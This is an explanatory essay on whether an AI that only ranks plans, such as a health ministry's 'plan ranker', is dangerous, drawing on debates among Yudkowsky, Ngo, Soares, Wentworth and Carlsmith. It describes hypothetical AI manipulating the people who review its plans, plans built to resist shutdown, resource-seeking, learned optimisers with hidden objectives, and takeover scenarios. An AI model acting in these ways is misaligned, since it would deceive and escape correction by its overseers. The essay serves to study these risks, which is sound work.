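# Selection versus control in optimisation: is a system that only ranks actions dangerous?

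## Selecting, controlling and ranking: the basic ideas

Optimisation means finding or producing something that does well by some standard, such as the shortest route between two towns or the cheapest design for a bridge. AI safety researchers use the word more broadly than engineers do, for any process that reliably produces results that would almost never occur by chance. Optimisation matters to them because many accounts of how an advanced AI system could do great damage start from a system that optimises strongly for the wrong thing.

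A system can optimise in two ways. A *selection process* tries or evaluates many options and outputs the ones that score well. A *control process* acts in the world along a single path and uses feedback to steer towards an outcome. A *ranker* is a system that scores options and outputs an order or a shortlist, but does not carry any of them out. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions and carries them out, usually over many steps.

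Suppose a health ministry acquires an AI system to help it cut deaths from a disease. The system scores a million plans and shows the best ten to a committee. The committee adopts one or none, and officials carry out any plan it adopts. The system never orders a vaccine or spends any money. This system, the *plan ranker*, will serve as the running example.

Most people at first think the plan ranker is fairly safe, because they think a system that does not act cannot do harm. Whether they are right depends on what optimisation is and where it takes place, and researchers have not agreed on either.

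### A small target in a large space

The usual starting point is a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high, by some preference, as the outcome that happened. If the fraction is one in a million, the process hit a target that covers a millionth of the space (the logarithm of the fraction gives a measure in bits). Most interesting targets are far smaller. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need many more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

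Yudkowsky has since put more weight on the observer. *Optimization*, a reference entry that he edited in May 2026 for LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, describes optimisation as a way of viewing a process that helps people predict its result. For example, people playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win even though they can't predict its next move. This approach fails for a ball rolling down a complicated mountainside. Someone who assumes that the ball will take the best route to the foot of the mountain will be wrong, because it drops into a pit on the way. To predict where it stops, they have to follow the slope step by step.

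Yudkowsky's measure was about outcomes, but the plan ranker narrows a list of a million plans to ten, so the arithmetic is less simple than it looks. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) took up this problem by asking what sort of thing the "space of possibilities" is. He concluded that people were using the word "optimiser" for two clusters of things that they ought to distinguish.

His main example of a selection process is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. The program constructs a candidate, such as one setting of all the weights in a neural network, gets direct feedback on how good it is, and tries again with a variation. After many rounds it outputs a single candidate. The program can construct any candidate in the space, and trying one does not change the quality of the others. Only the final output counts, so it doesn't matter how bad the discarded candidates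 were. The simplest selection process is a filter, which lets some items through and rejects the rest. A filter cannot optimise much because it makes only one pass, whereas natural selection repeats the pass every generation and can optimise much more.

His example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors, and actuators that change its course, and it needs something to turn the sensor readings into actuator movements. The missile flies only once, and each correction affects both how the flight ends and which corrections remain possible. The target is small only in comparison with all the flights the missile could have made but did not.

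This makes selection much easier to measure than control. An observer of simulated annealing has the space of candidates and the scoring function, and can compare the output with a randomly drawn candidate. For the missile, the observer has to decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided flight would have looked like. The observer may even have to infer the objective, since a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it.

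### Where the marks of the distinction fail

Demski had a set of features that seemed to separate the two clusters, and he tested each one on awkward cases, but he had no formal definition.

Selection and control often differ in the quality of their feedback, but this difference does not reliably separate them. A search algorithm can evaluate an option completely before settling on it, whereas the full result of a missile's flight arrives too late to be of use. If evaluation took no resources, a program could check every option and output the best. The more resources evaluation takes, the fewer options the program can check, and if it can check none, it has to produce a single good option by other means, which is control. But classifying systems by feedback quality would misplace some familiar cases. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, often works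 from imperfect feedback, and a game-playing program cannot evaluate a move directly, yet Demski regards both as selection. A thermostat would also still be a controller if its thermometer were perfect.

One possible way to distinguish control from selection is by whether choices change later options. A chess move opens some possibilities and closes others, while a candidate that simulated annealing has passed over remains as good as it was. The multi-armed bandit is a difficult case for this criterion. In this textbook problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Pulling a lever doesn't change any machine's odds, so the criterion classifies the gambler's task as selection. Demski thinks that is wrong because each pull wins or loses real money as well as providing information.

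That led him to his preferred way of telling selection from control, the difference between offline and online algorithms. Only the final result of an offline algorithm matters, so a million useless iterations do no damage if the last one is good, whereas every result of an online algorithm matters as it comes. An engineer who trains a neural network for weeks in a laboratory would hesitate to train it live on a website, because training can make performance much worse for a while before it gets better. By this test, the plan ranker is very clearly a selection process, since it discards 999,990 plans and nobody falls ill because of them. But the test fails on evolution, because natural selection is about as clear a case of selection as there is, yet it looks much more like an online process than an offline one.

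Demski's remaining criterion is whether a term describes a system's internal structure or its external behaviour. "Selection process" describes a system that works internally by trying options and evaluating them, whereas "controller" describes how well a system performs, whatever mechanism it uses. But people can analyse either kind of system from the inside or the outside. Machine-learning researchers analyse a selection process from the outside when they ask how well a trained network will do on new data, and decision theorists analyse a controller from the inside when they break it down into beliefs, goals and plans.

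So Demski concluded that the distinction may be between kinds of analysis rather than kinds of objects, with some objects more often suited to one kind of analysis than the other. He ended by admitting that he was probably "still somewhat confused" about the matter. If selection is partly a way of looking at a system, then calling the plan ranker a selection process tells us which part of the situation someone has looked at. This matters for safety because we cannot determine from the label alone what the system will bring about.

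### A selector inside a controller

Chess programs need to be analysed as both selection and control. In a real game, the program is a control process because it plays only one game and must continue from the position its earlier moves created, without taking any back. To choose each move, however, it uses selection, evaluating a huge number of possible moves separately and picking the best. Demski says that putting a search inside is the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

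*Searching for Search (old)*, an undated working draft on search in neural networks, contrasts climbing a hill that has a single peak with cracking a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. A climber who always steps upwards will reach the top of the hill, so exploring several paths helps little. A wrong guess at the hash gives no hint about the right one, so the only method is to try candidates one after another. A maze lies in between, because it has plenty of structure but one often cannot tell early on whether a corridor leads to the exit.

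When a controller contains a search, the search runs over a model of the world. We judge the search by how good its choices are according to that model, and the controller by what happens in the real environment. Demski therefore describes the distinction as one between map and territory, LessWrong's terms for a representation of the world and the world itself. A search can do no better than its map allows. This hardly limits a chess program, because the rules of chess are a perfect map of which moves are legal and where they lead. A model of how a disease spreads through a country, and of how clinics and patients will respond to a new programme, is far less accurate.

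Selection and control also nest in other ways. Engineers often produce a controller by selection, as when they train a network in a physics simulation and then let it run a robot. Evolution has produced controllers by selection in the real world. A good search algorithm, in turn, contains a small control process, because it has to decide which option to evaluate next and cannot recover the computing time each evaluation uses. A ranker that lacks the computing time to examine a million plans in depth would need such a process, but the process would steer only the ranker's own search.

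Richard Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, considered treating selection as the outer of these nested processes and control as the inner one, but doubted that ordering. In his example, a schoolchild who hopes to run a large company is too far from the goal to steer towards it and must first select a plan, while a chief executive mostly keeps a company on course. Ngo's doubt was that people may choose their plans to maintain a certain idea of who they are, which would put another control process outside the selection. A commenter on the post raised a stronger objection to the example, arguing that the schoolchild gets only one career, so the choice still counts as control. A dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the one the coach prefers is much closer to selection. On the commenter's account, the cases differ in how large a gap a model of the world has to bridge.

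By that standard, the plan ranker is less of a pure selector than it first appeared. It compares a million descriptions of disease programmes, rather than running the programmes and keeping the ten that saved the most lives. The ministry then gets one attempt at carrying out one plan.

### Rival ways to divide optimisation

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth (2021) thought the real distinction was between searching the territory and searching a map of it. In his example, someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. One method is to compare the rocks physically on a balance, one at a time, keeping the best so far. Another is to weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparison down the column. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first runs it on rocks and the second on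 numbers that stand for rocks.

The spreadsheet can be reused for other questions, including ones nobody had thought of when weighing the rocks. It also adds ways to go wrong, because the scale may drift, an entry may be corrupt, and somebody still has to go back to the pile and pick up the right rock. A commenter added that the map has to contain the right facts, since a column of weights doesn't help anyone find the most beautiful rock. All of this applies to the plan ranker, which searches entirely in a map. The committee and the officials perform its last step, which corresponds to going back to the pile.

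Demski counts evolution as selection because it tries out many organisms. Under Wentworth's distinction, evolution is control, because it samples real organisms in the real world and the "space of all DNA sequences" exists only in a biologist's model.

Other researchers instead distinguish what happens inside a system from what it does to its surroundings. Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, distinguished a program that solves a computational optimisation problem from a system that pushes its environment in a certain direction, as human beings do. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defined the second kind. An optimising system, in this definition, is a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of end points, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Builders on a construction site qualify because, if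 a vandal knocks down a wall at night, they rebuild it in the morning, and the site still ends up with the house in the blueprint. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, but billiard balls in motion do not, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest.

Flint looks for recovery from disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky's 2008 measure is based on how improbable the result is. Flint's definition also treats the engine and the thing it works on as one system, so no one has to say which part is doing the optimising. By this test, a plan ranker that runs once and then stops is hardly an optimising system as far as the disease is concerned, because it does nothing to correct the chosen plan if an official garbles it. The ministry as a whole, with its committee, officials and next annual review, may well be one.

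Adam Shimi, who reviewed Demski's essay, adopts Flint's definition for outward optimisation, uses "internal optimisation" for search, and treats the internal kind as a special case of the outward kind. This classification is correct if one draws the boundary tightly enough, because a running search pushes the computer's own memory towards a small set of states. It fails if the boundary includes the outside world, because a search over a bad model can find the best plan according to the model and achieve nothing in reality.

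In *Optimisation* (2026), Raymond Douglas draws the most recent distinction, between behaviour guided by predictions and behaviour shaped by selection. His scheme would class antibiotic resistance in bacteria as a result of selection and hacking into a secure computer as a result of prediction. His terms are easy to confuse with Demski's, because Douglas calls a program that searches ahead in the game Connect Four "predictive", while Demski treats that search as a model case of selection. Douglas's scheme would also make the plan ranker predictive, as long as it scores plans by forecasting their results.

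Douglas is concerned about people who mistake selection for prediction. They expect the system to cope with new situations better than it will, they read intention into it, and they underestimate how much optimisation has gone into it because they see no computation. His distinction is no clearer than the others. One commenter doubted whether gradient descent counts as selection, since it has no pool of candidates to cull. Another suggested that prediction is a kind of internal selection among hypotheses.

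### Learned optimisers

Demski wrote his essay in reply to the definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements "that score high according to some objective function", where the function is "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm that the system runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser because the search was done by its designer, not by the cap.

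The definition matters because of how engineers make neural networks. They use a learning algorithm that searches for better and better settings of the network's parameters, so the learning algorithm is an optimiser. The resulting network usually is not. An ordinary image classifier, for instance, applies what it learned in training without searching. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search, for example by predicting the results of various plans and picking one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". A plainer term is *learned optimiser*, meaning a trained system that searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective.

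Nobody wrote that inner objective down, so it can differ from the one the engineers trained on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Its objective may be to reach doors or to reach red things, and it behaves the same way in training in either case. The difference shows only in a maze with a blue door and a red object.

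The plan ranker is an optimiser under this definition because it is designed to search through plans for those with a high score. The network that scores the plans may also contain a learned optimiser, one produced by training, but it would be hard to tell. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and his colleagues conceded that researchers can see little of what goes on inside neural networks and have no general and precise definition of "optimiser" to check them against. Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define" and called the group's definition very mechanistic.

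Demski objected that it leaves out too much. He described a series of cases, from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. Only the chess program clearly contains a search. Yet a plant achieves complicated ends in a complicated environment without containing an explicit target, and to Demski things begin to look like agents somewhere before the chess program. A trained network might likewise push hard towards a bad outcome without any inner search, though he would not expect it to plan a betrayal. The 2019 paper allows for some of this in a footnote, which says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent and unsafe objective.

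### What does not act cannot do harm

There are good reasons for the intuition that a plan ranker is safe. A missile destroys things by flying into them, which a list of plans cannot do. A program that solves logic puzzles by brute force could keep getting faster and still affect the world outside the computer only through the people who read its answers. If an optimiser does damage by acting on the world, then removing its ability to act should remove the danger, however clever its search is.

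The chess program is hard to classify because its search only assigns values to moves and puts one at the top, and separate, simple code then plays that move. If a person replaces that code and plays the top move on a real board, the search becomes a ranker in the full sense, but the opponent loses just as badly. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in 2021 over how much of the danger lies in a search like this and how much in carrying out its results. The person can refuse to play the move, but how much protection that gives depends on whether someone who needs Stockfish to find good moves can recognise a bad one.

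## Does the danger lie in the search or in carrying out the plan?

Years before Demski wrote about selection and control, people were arguing about whether a human veto makes a strong search safe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question in May 2012 in a long critique of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

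### The 2012 argument over tool AI

Karnofsky thought the institute had paid too little attention to the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He saw no reason why a far more advanced AI could not work the same way. He described both a tool and an agent as first calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that would also score well.

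The plan ranker is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. His description is useful because it makes the calculation identical in a tool and an agent. If he was right, the danger arises only from carrying out the plan, and developers can run the search without that danger.

Part of Yudkowsky's reply, in June 2012, was about the display. A driver cares about only a few well-known features of a route, such as how long it takes. A plan for curing a disease has far more effects than any summary can list, so the program has to select which ones to mention. To select well, it would have to be taught what people care about, which is the problem Karnofsky hoped a tool would avoid.

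This reply shows that the committee could approve a bad plan because the summary left something out. It does not show that anything is wrong with the search, since a better summary would solve the problem. Yudkowsky made a stronger argument nine years later.

### A planner that only writes its plans down

In written conversations that MIRI hosted in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how difficult it is to make AI safe. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, moderated. Ngo opened by arguing that AI could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, whereas engineers train AI systems largely to predict text or answer questions.

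Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, even if its programmers consider the task an intellectual problem. One reader of the transcript objected that this is also true of a program that plays Pac-Man, whose best strategies hurt nobody. The objection is fair, because although every output affects the world, the danger depends greatly on what the search was about.

Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky drew the line between selection and control where Demski did. He asked, for example, whether a footballer dribbling a ball down the field counted as searching. Yudkowsky did not take up the distinction. He thought that a strong enough search is dangerous, and that the details of how it works matter much less.

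Ngo proposed a system that makes plans much better than any human's but, instead of carrying them out, "just writes them down for humans to look at". This is the plan ranker with a more powerful search. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select the plans it showed people, and why it should help to have people handle the plans. He imagined a superintelligence that designs tiny machines built from proteins. The laboratory would make the same molecules whether the system sent it the DNA sequences directly or a person read them and retyped them into an email.

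Yudkowsky's example is convincing because nobody can tell what a protein machine will do by reading its DNA sequence, so a person who retypes the sequence merely passes it on. A health official can understand a plan to move clinics closer to bus routes, because the official knows what buses and clinics are. The example therefore shows that having a person carry out a plan adds no safety when that person does not understand it. Experiments can help to show how often that will be the case.

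### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky also made the point in a way that does not depend on what the reader understands. In an earlier essay, he imagined an *outcome pump*, a time machine that keeps resetting the world until a chosen outcome happens. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building uses the pump to get her away from the building as fast as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The pump has no intelligence or malice, but it produces the outcome the man specified.

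In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to imagine a broken time machine whose outputs always lead to there being more paperclips. The machine has no mind, yet if a certain string of instructions would lead people to build something that kills them and makes paperclips, the machine may well print that string. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger is a fact about which outputs lead to which outcomes in the world, and that it exists whatever produces the outputs. He did allow that a superintelligence would be weaker than the time machine, since it would have to rig a lottery to win, while the time machine could win a fair one.

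Having a committee review the pump's plan does not help, because the committee's reading of it is one more event on the way to the outcome, so the pump prints a plan that the committee will approve. This is the best argument in the debate against relying on a human veto, but it assumes that the device selects by what actually happens after it prints something, including how the words affect the people who read them. The plan ranker has only a model of the world, and its designers may have it score each plan by what would happen if officials carried it out, without considering how the committee would react to the text.

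Another reader of the transcript wanted to separate outcome pumps, which we recognise by their results, from systems that choose actions by predicting consequences. Yudkowsky advised people to understand the work before the engines that do it. A third reader suspected that, in the history of physics, people thought about particular engines first and arrived at the concept of work that way. The order matters for safety because an engineer can only make a planner safer by changing the engine.

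### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call a planner like this dangerous may mean that its plan is dangerous if people follow it, or that a small change would turn the planner into a dangerous agent. Or they may mean that the planner is itself dangerous, even if nobody changes it or connects it to anything.

The outcome pump supports the claim that the plan is dangerous, but it cannot support the claim that the planner is dangerous in the way people usually fear, because the pump contains no agent that could scheme. Ngo's next proposal separated the plan from the planner more sharply.

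Ngo described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. If the situation is hypothetical, the plan would work for someone in it, but the planner is not trying to achieve anything in the real world. Ngo thought there was a real difference between this system and one that pursues goals in the situation it is actually in.

Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that such a planner was a coherent thing to build and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He had two reservations. First, training a system on hypothetical problems might not produce one that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as natural selection for having descendants did not produce people who care only about having descendants. Second, a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers. He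 also pointed out that anyone could give the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation. Without any change to the planner itself, its output would then be a powerful plan for the real world.

Soares said that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan that would work and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening system. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and a single line can feed one program's output into another.

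One line of code could turn the plan ranker into an agent, which is a good reason to think the ranker is close to something dangerous. If it writes its plans in enough detail, the ministry's programmers might connect it to the vaccine ordering system in an afternoon. But it isn't an agent until somebody adds that line. The ministry therefore has a reason to control who can connect the two systems. This does not show that the ranker will hurt anyone if nobody connects them.

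After the conversation, Ngo defined a consequentialist as something that has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve its own goals. By this definition, a system that reports the best plan for a hypothetical scenario does consequentialist reasoning but is not a consequentialist, while a system that chooses what to say in order to achieve its own goals is one. Yudkowsky had located the consequentialism in the work, so any system whose plans succeed would have it. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word differently. Ngo's usage is better suited to asking whether the planner itself is dangerous, while Yudkowsky's is better suited to asking whether the plan is dangerous.

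### Is the planner itself dangerous?

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to this question when they discussed manipulation. Ngo suggested that training might produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs protein machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. To avoid this, he said, the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He also doubted that the AI would divide its outputs into honest problem-solving and manipulation, since both lead to results.

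This reply is right about what 1% would mean in a very capable system. But it assumes that some of the planner's effort goes into working against its operators, and the debate contains two arguments for why that might happen. Ngo gave the first as a guess at what Yudkowsky would say: if people train a planner by rating its plans, it may learn to produce plans that get good ratings instead of plans that are good. Yudkowsky gave the second by comparing the planner to a self-driving car. A system trained to be very good at driving red cars should be able to drive blue ones too, and he thought a system that can plan its way around the obstacles in a hard scientific problem will probably be able to plan its way around people.

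The comparison with cars makes it more plausible that the planner could manipulate the committee if its search went in that direction, so it mainly supports the claim that the planner is close to something dangerous. The point about ratings concerns what the planner would aim at, so it bears more directly on whether the planner is itself dangerous. This point applies to any ranker trained on human approval.

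In a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, Joe Carlsmith has since argued that a capable system could be safe without having exactly the right goals. He accepts that a system which optimises extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world with almost nothing of value in it. But he thinks developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions and rejects options for rogue behaviour, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The motive to reject these options applies to actions rather than distant outcomes. It can be rough, or quite unlike a human scruple, as long as it works on the inputs the system actually receives.

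If Carlsmith is right, a planner might be able to find manipulative plans and still reliably decline to propose them. He still worries that a system with some long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its scruples do not rule out, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than humans and have strange drives. But his argument implies that we can't conclude a system is working against us just because it can search for powerful plans.

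### Plans that keep working when things go wrong

Soares thought that some of Yudkowsky's points had not got through, and he wrote them up a few days later. His one-line summary, "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition", is the clearest statement of the claim about plans.

Soares asked readers to imagine being handed a plan for becoming rich and admired by founding a company. Most such plans would fail. If this one succeeds almost every time anyone tries it, whatever competitors do and whatever goes wrong, it must contain instructions for noticing and getting round obstacles. It might include very good methods for analysing rivals and exploiting their weaknesses. Soares found such a plan frightening wherever it came from, because it would steer events towards its goal despite almost any resistance.

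Soares then argued that a plan can do this only if its parts work together. A plan to trade five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges, just loses an orange. If GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, wrote a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would be full of steps that undid one another. In a plan that works, the steps all push in the same direction, which Soares compared to the light in a laser. The mathematics of consistent choice shows that such a plan behaves as if it had a coherent preference, but not what that preference is.

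The laser comparison also shows why Soares expected trouble with human control. To hit a small and distant target, a laser beam has to be refocused when there is fog and redirected when there are mirrors. People who try to shut a project down or point it at a different goal are obstacles too, like the fog and mirrors. We would like the plan to cope with every obstacle except those people, which Soares thought was unnatural to ask for, though he did not call it impossible. According to Soares, Yudkowsky thought that someone who understood minds well enough could build one whose plans always failed in a chosen way, but that this would take deliberate work.

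This argument is strong for plans that succeed against nearly any opposition, but much weaker for the plans people normally use. A good vaccination plan has instructions for what to do when a refrigerator breaks or too few people turn up. Those instructions don't make the programme hard for a minister to cancel. A plan would be hard to cancel only if the search had scored cancellation as a failure and ranked plans that prevented it higher. A search that scores plans by deaths averted in the real world might do this if it were thorough enough. A committee could also ask for plans that a minister can stop on any day, but it would need a way to check that they could be stopped.

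Soares thought Ngo might accept his whole argument about lasers but disagree about what follows, concluding that people should do without them and use AI that relies on a huge number of shallow patterns. Soares did not expect such systems to be good enough to save the world or to destroy it. The disagreement was now about how hard the necessary tasks are, a question that evidence could help answer.

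### A ranked list of cancer plans

The case closest to the plan ranker comes from *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), in which Raymond Arnold reconstructs a conversation with Wentworth. Wentworth asked him to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with no agent involved.

Wentworth said that most of the plans likely to work would acquire resources, because almost any large undertaking needs them. He added that most would do so in ways that are bad for people. It takes little information to specify "get whatever you need and steer towards the goal", but human values are complicated, and specifying a plan that respects them takes much more. So only a tiny minority of the plans that cure cancer also leave everything else we care about intact.

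Arnold supposed that an optimistic researcher would read the plans and throw out the bad ones. He thought the researcher might not be able to tell which plans were bad, and might have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Wentworth thought the space of plans is so large that the hard part is finding a good one at all, whereas people picture an AI that offers a hundred plans, about half of them reasonable. He said the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people go wrong by locating it in an AI that decides to do things.

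Arnold and Wentworth's argument depends on where the plans come from. It would be close to decisive if the plan ranker drew its million plans at random from everything physically possible, but real systems do not do this. Carlsmith points out that developers begin by training today's models on a vast amount of human writing, which probably gives them many human-like concepts. When asked for ways to cut deaths from a disease, such a model will mostly suggest plans like those people have already suggested. The danger grows as the search moves away from familiar plans towards whatever scores best, so it matters how strongly the ranking selects.

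A commenter on the dialogue argued that even a careful reader faces a problem, because the real world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A plan for medical research would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and the researchers' understanding of the problem would change along the way. An AI asked for such a plan therefore has few options. It can fail to find one, or run out of time and memory. It can propose a plan that includes running another AI to make decisions as results arrive. Or it can ask for new information as events unfold and suggest one step at a time, each too obscure for people to judge. In the last two cases, people have to trust a system that reasons as it goes, even if it is called an adviser. The commenter conceded that enough fast trial and error might cure cancer without such a plan or system.

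For the plan ranker, this means that if a page reads "set up a national response centre run by the following software", the committee has reviewed only the decision to hand the matter over to the software, not really a plan for dealing with it.

### Chess, the Riemann hypothesis and cancer

Ngo replied to the dialogue by asking readers to replace "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks. The first were beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Later tasks included founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States and taking over the galaxy.

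Ngo said the argument clearly fails for chess, because engineers have built programs that beat grandmasters and nothing terrible has happened. He thought it very likely fails for the poem, and he guessed it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure each time, so something else has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. The dialogue had not included that explanation.

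This objection shows that the difficulty of the task and the number of bad solutions cannot be the whole reason for thinking a list of cancer plans is dangerous, though it does not show that the list is safe.

One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis seems very hard but is also isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it. Starting a large company is hard and entangled with the real world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why danger should begin at that level rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that no one knows the threshold, but suggested that an AI able to outwit business competitors is not far from noticing that it could outwit people in general.

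Other commenters tried to defend the argument even for chess. One said that a general AI with the goal of winning would get a copy of Stockfish, or acquire whatever resources it needed, rather than study openings. Another imagined a player asking an AI for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The AI might advise the player to ask the grandmaster how his recent trip to Madrid went, so that the grandmaster realises the player knows about his affair and loses gracefully. Chess programs never do this because they deal only with the chessboard and their designers can state the goal completely.

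Ngo answered that a highly goal-directed AI would do undesirable things with almost any task, so we can't learn much about the task from these examples. He was asking how goal-directed the *first* AI able to do a task would have to be. Humans have taken over the planet but have not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them for the first much more than the second. Engineers might instead build systems that are strong at science and comparatively weak at seizing power.

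### The proof of 2026

Unlike chess, two of Ngo's examples were still hypothetical when he wrote this, but one no longer is. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day by running several checking programs on it.

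It followed a run of such results. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts how Alpöge used Claude in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Williams writes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released hundreds of further results in October.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to help with the calculation. Nothing like that happened when the hypothesis was actually proved. Ngo guessed correctly that the first AI to help prove it did not have to be one that takes over the world. A problem that people have failed to solve for 167 years can still have a solution that is harmless to find and use.

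The 2026 results confirm something that both Yudkowsky and Ngo already thought possible, so they don't count against Yudkowsky's view. When Ngo asked him in 2021 whether that view ruled out AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, Yudkowsky said that it ruled out very little. He thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that did not pursue goals than an AI scientist that did not. He said that if a machine-checkable proof were enough to save the world, he would immediately work on that instead.

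Claude, which found the proof, does not closely match the system either man imagined. Yudkowsky had imagined a shallow system with a vast memory for mathematical patterns and a deep search. Ngo had imagined a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps nothing else. Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software, draft letters and carry out long tasks on computers. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a planner is close to something dangerous, because developers did not need a general system to prove a theorem, yet one they built was among the first to succeed.

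Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof is best read the same way. According to Williams, he called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" that people had named in advance. He compared the announcement to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not suitable for an ordinary bomb, but most of the enrichment work needed for one has been done. Williams also describes the opposite possibility, that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

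What we can learn from the proof also depends on how much Claude did by itself. *Quanta Magazine* described months of repeated work under expert guidance, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Alpöge said that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A sceptic could say that the human expert supplied the direction, but that explanation does not apply to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic reported in August that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a different result as a by-product. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist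 check the work.

One of the 2022 replies to Ngo gives a stronger reason for caution. The commenter who thought a general AI would seek resources also said it would not bother if it already had enough and could see a path to a solution. Claude worked for a company that had a great deal of computing power and strongly wanted the problem solved. The proof shows what such a system does when its owners are generous, but it is weaker evidence of what the same system would do with a goal they were unwilling to fund.

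### From proofs to plans

The way the proof was checked shows why mathematics is such a favourable case. Torres describes four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the announcement. The questions are whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Nobody has to trust Claude, or even understand the argument, to answer them. That was fortunate, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A reader can accept the theorem without following any instructions, so the claim that the plan is dangerous if people follow it hardly applies.

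The plan ranker's output has none of these advantages. No program can check that a plan will halve the deaths from a disease, because that depends on clinics, patients, officials and the disease. People can check parts of the plan, such as the budget or the dose of a drug, but the only complete test is to carry it out, and by then any harm is done. If the plan ran to 250,000 pages, the committee could not have a machine check it, as the mathematicians did.

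Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed tasks that fall between proving a theorem and making a plan of this kind. Yudkowsky argued that science is riskier than mathematics because people have to understand and judge the results, and because the AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. The AI may also have to design experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects. He thought an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting would be more dangerous than one that did mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one that ran its own experiments. Ngo saw a smooth range from equations in physics to people running around in physical bodies. He thought a system could have a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world without having all of it.

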